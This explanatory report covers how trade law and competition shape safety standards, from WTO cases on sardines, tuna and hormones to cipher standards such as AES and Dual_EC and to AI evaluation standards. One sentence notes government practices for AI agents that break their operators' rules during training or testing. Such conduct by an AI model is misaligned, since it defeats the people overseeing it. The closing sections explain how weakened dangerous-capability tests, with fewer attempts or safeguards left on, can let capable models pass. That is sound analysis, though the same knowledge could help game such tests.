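The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995, covers trade in goods. It defines technical regulations as compulsory product rules and standards as voluntary ones.

| Provision | What it says about technical regulations |
|---|---|
| Article 2.2 | They must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met |
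| Article 2.4, main rule | Governments must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts, as a basis for them |
| Article 2.4, exception | Governments need not do so if the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for their objective |
| Article 2.5 | If a regulation has a listed objective, such as safety, and follows an international standard, judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle unless a complainant proves otherwise |

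The listed objectives are national security, preventing deception, and protecting health, safety and the environment. Governments may pursue others.

To apply the necessity test in Article 2.2, WTO judges consider how much the regulation contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the harm would be without it. They usually then compare it with an alternative. The regulation will probably fail if the alternative would restrict trade less, work equally well and be reasonably available. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the WTO's example of fire doors. Governments should require a door to resist fire for 30 minutes rather than to be made of steel one inch thick, because the steel rule shuts out other materials that resist fire just as long. China's WAPI mandate had the same fault of prescribing a specific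 design instead of the performance required.

Under Article 5.1.2 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government may check imports no more strictly than necessary to be adequately confident that they meet its requirements, considering the risks if they don't. The agreement does not cover the requirements governments set for their own purchases, so a ministry could demand a very strict test of the AI it uses without having to defend the test under the agreement.

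### Sardines and the force of an international standard

The leading case on Article 2.4 concerned the labelling of tinned fish. A 1989 European regulation let sellers use the word "sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for fish like Peru's. USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, an American government summary, records that Peru complained in March 2001, won on appeal in September 2002 and reached a settlement with Europe in July 2003.

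In Peru's case against Europe, the WTO's appeal judges, known as the Appellate Body, held that an international standard counts under the agreement even if the body that wrote it did not reach consensus. They also held that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it, and that a government may not use only the relevant parts it likes. Their third finding helps governments that depart from a standard, because it required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate for Europe's objectives. The lower panel had put the burden of proof on Europe.

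Peru met that burden. Europe had argued that its consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European species, but the panel found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states. A government that departs from an international standard therefore needs evidence for the facts it relies on, even though the other side formally bears the burden of proof.

### Tuna and the choice of a stricter level

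In the second case, Mexico challenged the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna. In the eastern tropical Pacific, some fleets find tuna by chasing the dolphins that swim above them and setting nets around both. The United States refused the label to tuna caught there by this method. A regional conservation agreement, the AIDCP, allowed its own dolphin-safe label if observers saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured. Mexico wanted American shops to accept both labels.

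A WTO panel found the American rule for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels stricter than necessary, but the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2012. Being chased by tuna boats can harm dolphins even if none die in the nets, for example by separating calves from their mothers. Mexico's alternative, accepting the AIDCP label, would have achieved less than the American rule because it would have let more tuna caught in harmful conditions be labelled "dolphin-safe".

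The judges also decided that the AIDCP's label was not an international standard, because countries could join the AIDCP only by invitation. To count as international, a standards body must be open to all WTO members, without discrimination, at every stage of drafting. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, notes that the judges examined the quality of a standard more carefully before giving it legal force.

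By this test, CEN and CENELEC are regional bodies, and a NIST guideline is a national document. Neither their standards nor NIST's guidelines get the legal weight of international standards unless a body such as ISO adopts them. This gives the United States another reason to send its Zero Drafts to formal standards bodies. American officials also promote American standards directly. CyberScoop's *US wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (2026) quotes a White House cyber official who promised "diplomacy efforts to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms".

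### Why an exporter can gain from a weak standard

Suppose ISO adopts a safety standard for AI-controlled household robots that requires them to refuse at least 90% of dangerous commands in a test, but one country requires 99%. A foreign manufacturer's robots refuse 93%, so they meet the ISO standard but not the country's.

1. Countries that adopt the 90% figure get the presumption in Article 2.5. The stricter country does not.
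2. The stricter country must notify other WTO members of its draft if it could significantly affect their trade, allow time for comments and, on request, explain its reasons.
3. The manufacturer asks its own government to object. That government argues that 90% is effective and appropriate, and that 99% restricts trade more than necessary.
4. If the dispute goes to a panel, the stricter country must pay for lawyers and evidence. If it loses and keeps its rule, the other country may get permission to impose retaliatory tariffs.

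If ISO had chosen 99%, the manufacturer would have had a much weaker case. The manufacturer's government therefore has a reason to argue for 90% in the ISO committee years before any dispute. The weaker figure would still apply to the stricter country even if that country voted against it.

Exporters mostly have an incentive to oppose requirements that are stricter than the standard. A country that required only 80% would also contradict the standard, but exporters would have no reason to complain because they could still sell their robots there. The people at risk from the robots cannot bring a case because only governments can.

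*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines keep legal compliance out of standards so that the standards don't create trade barriers. Drafters may have good reason not to copy one country's law into an international standard, but leaving the law out makes it harder to include the level of safety it requires.

### The right to choose a level of protection

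Defenders of the agreement answer that it lets each country choose its own level of safety. Under its preamble, no country should be prevented from taking measures needed to protect health or safety "at the levels it considers appropriate". The tuna case supports them, because the panel found that Mexico had not shown the AIDCP standard to be effective and appropriate at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The country in the robot example could likewise say that its objective is to keep failures below 1%, which a 90% standard cannot achieve.

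This defence has limits. Judges can infer a government's aims from the design of the rule rather than accept the government's own description. The rule must also treat foreign products fairly. The United States won on necessity but lost on discrimination, because its rules were strict about the fishing method used by Mexico's fleet and much less strict about dangers to dolphins elsewhere. It responded by tightening its requirements for tuna from other fisheries, which gave dolphins more protection, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rules in 2018.

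The defenders have the better reading of the law. The agreement does not make an international standard a legal maximum, and a rich government with good evidence can usually defend a stricter rule. The pressure comes more from cost and uncertainty, which affect small countries most. AI regulators may also struggle to supply the evidence. Engineers can estimate how many head injuries a lower deceleration limit would prevent, but nobody can yet estimate as confidently how many attacks a model would prevent by refusing 99% of dangerous requests instead of 90%.

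### Codex before and after 1995

Trade law can give existing standards new weight, as it did with Codex food standards. Before 1995, governments could largely choose whether to accept them. The WTO's agreement on food safety, a companion to the one on technical barriers, then named Codex as a source of international standards. Article 3.1 requires governments to base their food safety measures on such standards, but Article 3.3 lets them seek a higher level of protection if they have a scientific justification or a proper risk assessment.

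The main dispute was over growth hormones for cattle, which American farmers used and Europe had banned. In 1991 the Codex Commission rejected proposed limits for hormone residues in meat. Adopting limits would have implied that meat below them was acceptable. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreements took effect, the commission adopted limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. In 2012 it adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. The United States supported these limits, while the EU and China opposed them.

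| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of yes and no votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53.2% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 50.7% |

If one supporter had voted the other way in 2012, the result would have been a tie.

The change in Codex's vote on hormones between 1991 and 1995 fits the theory that exporters fight harder for a lenient standard once it has legal force. But it doesn't prove that the WTO changed anyone's vote, because attendance differed between the meetings and delegates had other reasons to change their minds. Codex was also already divided over hormones in 1991, before the WTO agreements. Nor did trade law guarantee that exporters would win. In the late 1990s, Codex held back limits for a hormone that increases milk production.

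The safety of the adopted limits is also disputed. Codex's scientific advisory committee had judged residues below those limits safe, but European opponents questioned the evidence and also objected for reasons other than toxicity. The votes therefore show a conflict over trade more clearly than a loss of safety.

Europe's experience afterwards supports both sides of the argument about national choice. The United States and Canada brought WTO cases against the hormone ban, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against Europe because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The ruling did not require Europe to accept the Codex limits. Europe kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, which hurt exporters in unrelated industries.

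Both Codex proposals would have failed under ISO's two-thirds voting rule, so exporters who wanted a weak AI standard from ISO would probably have to win the argument during drafting.

### Complaints about AI rules at the WTO

WTO members have begun to question each other's AI rules. The EU notified them of its proposed AI Act in November 2021. The following March, China raised a "specific trade concern", a formal complaint that members discuss in committee without a judge. China said the proposal defined AI systems too broadly, and it asked the EU to drop a power for market authorities to see a system's source code. The EU replied that authorities would have to give reasons for each request and that they needed this access to check high-risk systems. China later also objected to the Act's conformity checks and penalties.

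Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, found that the complaint had little effect. The EU explained its proposal but took almost nothing from China's comments, and the final definition remained broad. The EU also kept the power to see source code, although the final Act allows this only after tests and checks of the provider's documents prove insufficient.

Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade up to mid-2025, 25 of them raised since 2020. China had to answer 19 of the 47, the EU 16 and the United States three. Many of the concerns produced no change. Members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times between 2017 and November 2025, and Lachmann saw no sign that China was willing to change it. In June 2023, China questioned the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for digital products, according to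 the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023). The EU adopted those rules the next year.

Formal trade disputes threaten national safety requirements less than they did in the 1990s. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since the end of 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing to this body, which has no members. Even before that, litigation was rare. Of 57 disputes that involved the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, only 11 led to findings under it.

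It is also unclear how much AI regulation the agreement covers. A robot is a good, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and services come under a different WTO agreement with looser rules on standards. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) analyses the AI Act under both agreements and considers how its bans on practices such as social scoring may conflict with them. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) argues that WTO rules are not suited to governing AI.

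These cases suggest that large powers can keep AI rules they care about. They don't show what happens in smaller countries, or how often officials weaken a draft before notifying it. Some changes that trade officials seek would also be useful. Wasi and colleagues argue that incompatible AI rules are a trade barrier that burdens small firms most, because a large developer can more easily afford to repeat the same assessment in several countries.

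### Clauses that protect source code

Some trade agreements limit what a regulator may demand to see. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has one of the broadest such clauses. Under Article 19.16, a government may not require a company from another member country to give access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling or using the software. The clause is meant to stop governments from forcing companies to hand over trade secrets, which local competitors might then obtain.

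As an exception, the same article lets regulators and courts order a company to provide code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A regulator could therefore demand the code of a medical AI system after it had harmed patients. It is less clear whether a regulator could require every developer to submit code before selling anything. A developer could argue that a standing requirement is not a "specific" inspection, and the regulator could answer that it examines each product separately.

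Other agreements set different limits. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, protects only mass-market software, does not mention algorithms and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement between the EU and Britain explicitly applies its general exceptions, which cover measures needed to protect health, to certification procedures. This gives European regulators a stronger legal basis for examining code before a product goes on sale.

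These clauses matter less for most AI safety tests than they might seem to, because evaluators can measure whether a model resists jailbreaks or helps with an attack by giving it prompts, without reading any code. A language model's behaviour also depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and it is unclear whether these count as source code or as an algorithm. The clauses could matter more for checks on how a company trained its model or built its safeguards, because outside testing may not reveal this.

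In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew US support for source-code rules in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators settled on in 2024 left those rules out.

### American deals and threats since 2025

The Trump administration has used tariffs to seek changes in other countries' digital rules. In an August 2025 joint statement, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without saying which rules they meant. The agreement that Malaysia signed in October 2025 goes further by barring it from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business. Malaysia must also consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests.

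Some deals also require countries to accept products that meet American standards. In July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept cars built to American safety rules and medical devices that American regulators had approved. If a later deal did the same for AI, the effect would depend on what the American standard required. Accepting cars that have passed demanding crash rules takes little protection away from a country, but it could lose much more if it accepted AI products because they followed a voluntary framework with no minimum requirements.

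American deals can also raise requirements. In the August 2025 statement, the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep advanced technology from reaching "destinations of concern". The next month, as part of a wider technology deal, Britain and the United States agreed that their AI institutes would work together on measurement and standards for AI models. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, and press reports linked the decision to American complaints about Britain's digital tax and food standards. But the institutes kept working together and published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

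American trade threats have had mixed results. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has resisted more. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission published the code in July with a chapter on safety and security. Trump threatened in August to put tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. In December the Commission still fined the social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms.

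Canada backed down over a tax, and nobody has shown that American pressure removed a particular AI safety requirement. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is the most plausible example, but delays in writing the standards and the EU's own worries about competitiveness explain much of that decision. A country that depends more on American trade would find this pressure harder to resist, and it may have no alternative to American wording ready. Sekine points out that the EU does not promote AI governance in its trade agreements, so it relies on other countries to copy its law voluntarily.

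## Cases where competition kept or raised the requirement

Competition has also kept safety requirements strict and sometimes made them stricter. The clearest cases come from encryption, the same field as the weakened radio ciphers. Since the late 1990s, some standards bodies have published candidate ciphers and invited anyone, including rival designers, to attack them before adopting any.

### AES and the rival teams

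In 1997 NIST began looking for a replacement for DES, the US government's encryption standard. DES had a 56-bit key, and in July 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes the contest NIST ran to choose the replacement, AES.

NIST used public comments and a workshop to settle its criteria before it had any entries, which made it harder to fit the test to a favourite. Each cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to publish their designs, and anyone would be able to use the winner without paying royalties. Companies and academics from twelve countries submitted 15 ciphers. Without royalties to win, they competed largely for reputation, and breaking a rival's cipher was a good way to earn it. During the first conference, in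 August 1998, members of two other teams worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry.

NIST chose five finalists in 1999. Three came mainly from American companies: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, and Twofish. An international team of academics designed Serpent, and two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed Rijndael. Each cipher repeats a scrambling step, called a round, and cryptographers look for weaknesses by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Members of the Twofish team attacked such versions of MARS, Serpent and Rijndael, and one of Serpent's designers did the same to RC6. With a 128-bit key, Rijndael has ten rounds. The best attacks worked against seven and needed the encrypted form of almost every possible block of data.

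In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael for what it called the best combination of security, speed and flexibility, according to Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000). Security came first, but once weak designs had been eliminated, speed also counted in the choice among the strong ones. Attacks had reached only nine of the 32 rounds in Serpent, a rival cipher, which suggests it had a larger safety margin than Rijndael, although rounds in different ciphers are not directly comparable.

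The choice has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its kind. But the attack covers only seven of the ten rounds, and the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted.

### ZUC, a Chinese cipher in 4G

By 2009 the 4G standard had two sets of ciphers, one based on AES. In May that year 3GPP's security group agreed to add a third set, designed in China, so that the Chinese authorities would permit its use there. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed its cipher, ZUC. ETSI/SAGE's *Specification of the 3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms 128-EEA3 & 128-EIA3* (2011) records what happened next.

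SAGE, the group that had designed the GPRS cipher GEA-1 in secret, now had ZUC evaluated in three phases, first by its own experts, then by two paid academic teams, and then by the public. Before recommending ZUC, SAGE wanted a high security margin and a clear reason for every component, as well as no known practical attacks.

The public phase began in August 2010, and by the end of the year outsiders had found three faults. Two of them could make different keys produce the same starting state, the kind of fault that cut GEA-1's security from 64 bits to 40. The third let an attacker forge the tag that shows a message is genuine. One of the faults had been introduced only months earlier, when the designers changed the cipher to resist an attack that a student was investigating. That attack turned out to rest on a false assumption.

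The designers reversed that change, repaired the other faults and proved that the new starting procedure preserved the whole key. SAGE then asked for about six more months of public review. Reviewers found no significant new problems, and 3GPP's security group accepted ZUC in 2011, before any manufacturer had built it into phones.

China's market was large enough to make 3GPP accept a condition about the cipher's country of origin, but 3GPP did not lower the security level. China also gained more than it had with WAPI, because its cipher became part of a global standard.

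### HAWK's withdrawal

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. By 2026 it had survived two years of expert review in a more recent NIST contest. On 28 July Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack but lost about half their key strength.

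Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. They confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026). Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

Competition helped cause the weakness in HAWK as well as expose it. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of its designers, explains that the team deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far" compared with methods already standardised. Three or four earlier attacks had come close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so HAWK might have failed without AI. But AI can make this kind of outside review much easier.

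### Dual_EC_DRBG, a weak standard that outsiders had criticised

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, designed a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Programs use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often read messages encrypted with those keys.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. It takes its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret from *sP*. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply the output point by *d*, which gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and so learn the next secret and predict everything that follows. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities quickly. Whoever created *Q* by multiplying *P* by a chosen number can calculate *d*.

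*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes how the random number generator Dual_EC became a standard. ISO and IEC were already writing a standard without it, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the 2003 draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. The final international standard of 2005 also included Dual_EC.

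NIST adopted the generator in June 2006, although outsiders had identified faults. In March a Norwegian researcher, Kristian Gjøsteen, had told NIST that the output was biased, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven called the generator insecure. Producing fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and closed the back door. John Kelsey, one of NIST's editors, had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it and had forbidden him to discuss the idea publicly.

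In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly explained how the back door could work. NIST kept Dual_EC, saying it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, and the NSA reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them. The standards bodies withdrew their support only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness.

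Dual_EC shows that publishing an algorithm does not ensure that its faults are fixed. As with ZUC, outsiders found serious faults in Dual_EC before its adoption, but NIST was free to ignore them. NIST also depended on the NSA for expertise. In a draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys".

### What lost trust cost the NSA

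In 2014 the United States proposed two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck, for an ISO standard on ciphers for small devices. According to *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), the NSA wanted companies that sell to the American government to use the ciphers, and its officials thought ISO approval would make this more likely. Delegates from Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, said that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

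The NSA published the ciphers in 2013 but did not publish a paper on its security analysis until 2017. The paper put the margin, the share of rounds that known attacks do not reach, at more than 25% for every version. Delegates used the paper's figures to calculate margins of at most 18.2% for Speck and less than 25% for several versions of Simon. The NSA attested that it knew of no technique for exploiting either cipher. But at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, its representatives would not say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not published.

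Pressure from delegates raised the security level in the proposal. A cipher encrypts data in blocks, and an eavesdropper may learn something when an encrypted block repeats. With *n*-bit blocks, a repeat becomes likely after about 2^(n/2) blocks. That is 100 megabytes of data for 48-bit blocks, 34 gigabytes for 64-bit blocks, and about 300 billion gigabytes for 128-bit blocks. The NSA's representatives first dropped the versions with 48-bit blocks and then, in spring 2017, every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits.

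It was not enough. The proposal needed two thirds of the countries voting yes or no.

| Ballot result | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The proposal met the threshold once, but the objections continued and the committee held another ballot. In April 2018 the countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted eight to four, with four abstentions, to cancel the project. The United States, which in the early 2000s had replaced a draft that most countries supported, could not add two ciphers that nobody had broken.

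NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* notes that ISO still published standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags. The Wuhan decision did not establish that the ciphers were weak, as the experts who cancelled the project said. Experts who distrust a sponsor can reject a sound design as well as a bad one, so an honest sponsor has a strong reason to explain its choices early.

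The elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 are another example. They secure much of the web, and the NSA supplied the "seed" numbers behind them without explanation. A computer turned each seed into a curve by hashing it, a process that is easy to run forwards but not backwards. The NSA could not have chosen a weak curve and worked back to its seed, but it could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reported a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences. It also reported that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had announced a $12,000 prize for recovering them.

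On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had taken less than half an hour to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda reported reproducing the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). If the NSA made the seeds this way, a back door is much less plausible, because the agency had far fewer seeds to choose from. For example, if the clock counted seconds and each reading gave one seed, a whole year would offer only about 32 million seeds, too few for a realistic chance of finding a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion. The NSA could have avoided 26 years of suspicion by recording how it made the seeds.

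### Strict markets that pull others up

Strict requirements can also spread because exporters find it easier to follow them everywhere. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). In 1970 Congress let California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 it raised the national limits to California's level and again let California go further. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe.

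The California effect requires a rich market where people want strict rules, and exporters that benefit when their competitors must follow the same rules. It can also depend on political permission. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions cancelling federal approval for several of California's newer vehicle rules.

Anu Bradford's Brussels effect can work without other governments changing their laws. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she lists five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and its government must want strict ones. The rules must target something that cannot relocate to escape them, such as European consumers rather than an investment fund. Companies must also find it impractical to make a separate version for other markets.

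For AI, the last condition is the most doubtful, because companies can vary a filter by country much more cheaply than a trained model. A company will sell the strict version everywhere if that costs less than maintaining a second version. If selling the strict version outside Europe would lose it $20 million in sales, it will not spend $100 million to train a second model for those markets, but it will spend $100,000 to switch off a filter in them.

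Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond the EU, particularly its rules for high-risk systems sold by large American companies. That expectation is reasonable for documentation and risk management, which companies prefer to organise once for all markets. But companies can also withhold products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model there, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which makes them even less likely to spread, because companies have no reason yet to adopt protections that the EU doesn't enforce.

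### Experts from rival countries

Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting*, found that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily worked together on technical AI standards, but governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributes the difference to who the members are, which issues they discuss and what each side can gain, but calls her evidence preliminary.

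The cipher cases fit this finding. European and Chinese experts repaired ZUC together. Positions on Simon and Speck did not follow alliances, since Russia supported the American proposal in 2015 while Germany and Norway opposed it. But cryptographers have an unusually clear shared test, because anyone can check whether an attack works. Experts who agree on how to measure an AI model's behaviour may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

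*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It identifies shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems as two areas that may be suitable for cooperation. Work on weapons-related tests is harder to share because a detailed question about making a pathogen can itself help an attacker.

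### What the stronger cases had in common

AES, ZUC and HAWK all had public methods and outside attackers with something to gain. Rival teams wanted to win, academics wanted to publish, and Anthropic could demonstrate its model's abilities. Researchers studying the secret ciphers of the 1990s first had to extract the design from a radio or get it from an anonymous source. Dual_EC's critics had the design but could not make NIST act on what they found.

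A standards body is more likely to act when the users of its standard will bear the harm. American agencies were going to protect their own data with AES, so a weak cipher would have hurt them. Employers with OHSAS 18001 certificates likewise paid part of the cost of injuries. The NSA, by contrast, stood to gain from a flaw in Dual_EC as long as nobody else could exploit it.

When a market is too large for companies to leave, its government has leverage to press its demands, whether or not they improve safety. China used the size of its market both to demand WAPI, whose cipher was secret, and to get the ZUC cipher into 4G. China's market gave 3GPP a reason to put ZUC through a public review, which made it safer. Europe's market could do the same for AI, but most of the standards that would specify what a safe system has to achieve are unfinished.

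## How the same pressures would change an AI evaluation standard

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. By December 2026, governments and companies had published a good deal about how to run such tests, but very little about which results should keep a model off the market. Competition can't lower a limit that nobody has set, so it is more likely to affect the details of the tests and whether anyone sets a limit at all.

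### Methods without limits

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the draft explains how to choose one, run it and report the results. In November NIST added its draft practices for measuring uplift. Between the two drafts, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing without being told to. The practices range from monitoring the agents to notifying the government.

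NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington national security institute, says NIST wants to develop industry-wide standards for agents and adapt them for international bodies. The brief presents the initiative as a response to Chinese companies' push for market share.

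The international network of AI safety institutes has changed in a similar way to its American member. The United States helped found it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by February 2026 its name had changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American participation now aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network has published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, along with questions its members have not settled.

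OpenAI made its own proposal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September. It wants the United States to lead work on global standards for the most capable models, especially those that help build their successors. But the company says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

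On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further by calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing.

| Text or proposal | What it covers | Closest thing to a limit |
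|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | None |
| The network's agreed practices | Automated evaluations | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's ten practices | Preventing and handling incidents | None |
| China's proposed guideline | Generative AI risks such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models | None that Xinhua reported |
| OpenAI, September | Measuring automated research, human oversight, incident reports | Shared severity levels for incidents |
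| OpenAI, November | When developers may build more capable models | Thresholds, with the figures left open |

Xinhua quotes the Chinese regulator's claim that its guideline was the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. China has a domestic standard with numerical pass marks, but they cover common kinds of unacceptable content, not a model's ability to help with an attack.

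### Seven settings of a dangerous-capability test

Suppose a standard contains this requirement: "The developer shall test, through repeated attempts, whether the model can break into a protected computer network." The developer passes if the model fails to break in, so anything that makes the attack harder for the model makes the standard more lenient. The requirement leaves seven test settings unspecified.

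| Setting | Strict choice | Lenient choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Several networks, including some with ordinary defences | One network that hardly any attacker could enter |
| Tools | Hacking software and the ability to run code | Text only |
| Attempts | 200 | 10 |
| Safeguards | One test with them on and another with them off | On only |
| Pass mark | No successful attack | Success in up to 5% of attempts |
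| Examiner | Assigned by a public body | Chosen and paid by the developer |
| Consequence | No release until the developer fixes the problem | A paragraph in a report |

Each lenient choice is compatible with the requirement's wording, so a committee could keep that wording and put the changes in an annex that few people outside the industry would read.

A model needs to be tested both with and without its safeguards. Testing it with refusals and filters switched on shows what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Testing it with them off shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do with an open-weight model after removing its refusals.

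OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that evaluators should disclose the system they tested, its tools, the resources available and how they drew out its abilities. It also mentions the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through the task. Disclosure would let readers spot a lenient test but would not make the test stricter. The list does not include a pass mark or a consequence for failing.

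### How cutting the attempts weakens the test

If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that breaks into the network in 2% of attempts has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts in a test, so the test reveals its ability only 18% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of revealing a 2% ability | Highest success rate the test can't rule out if every attempt fails |
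|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.5% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. After ten failures, an examiner still can't rule out that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. A criminal who runs the same model 200 times will almost certainly get in. If a committee cuts the attempts from 200 to 10, the standard still requires "repeated attempts", but most models with this ability will pass.

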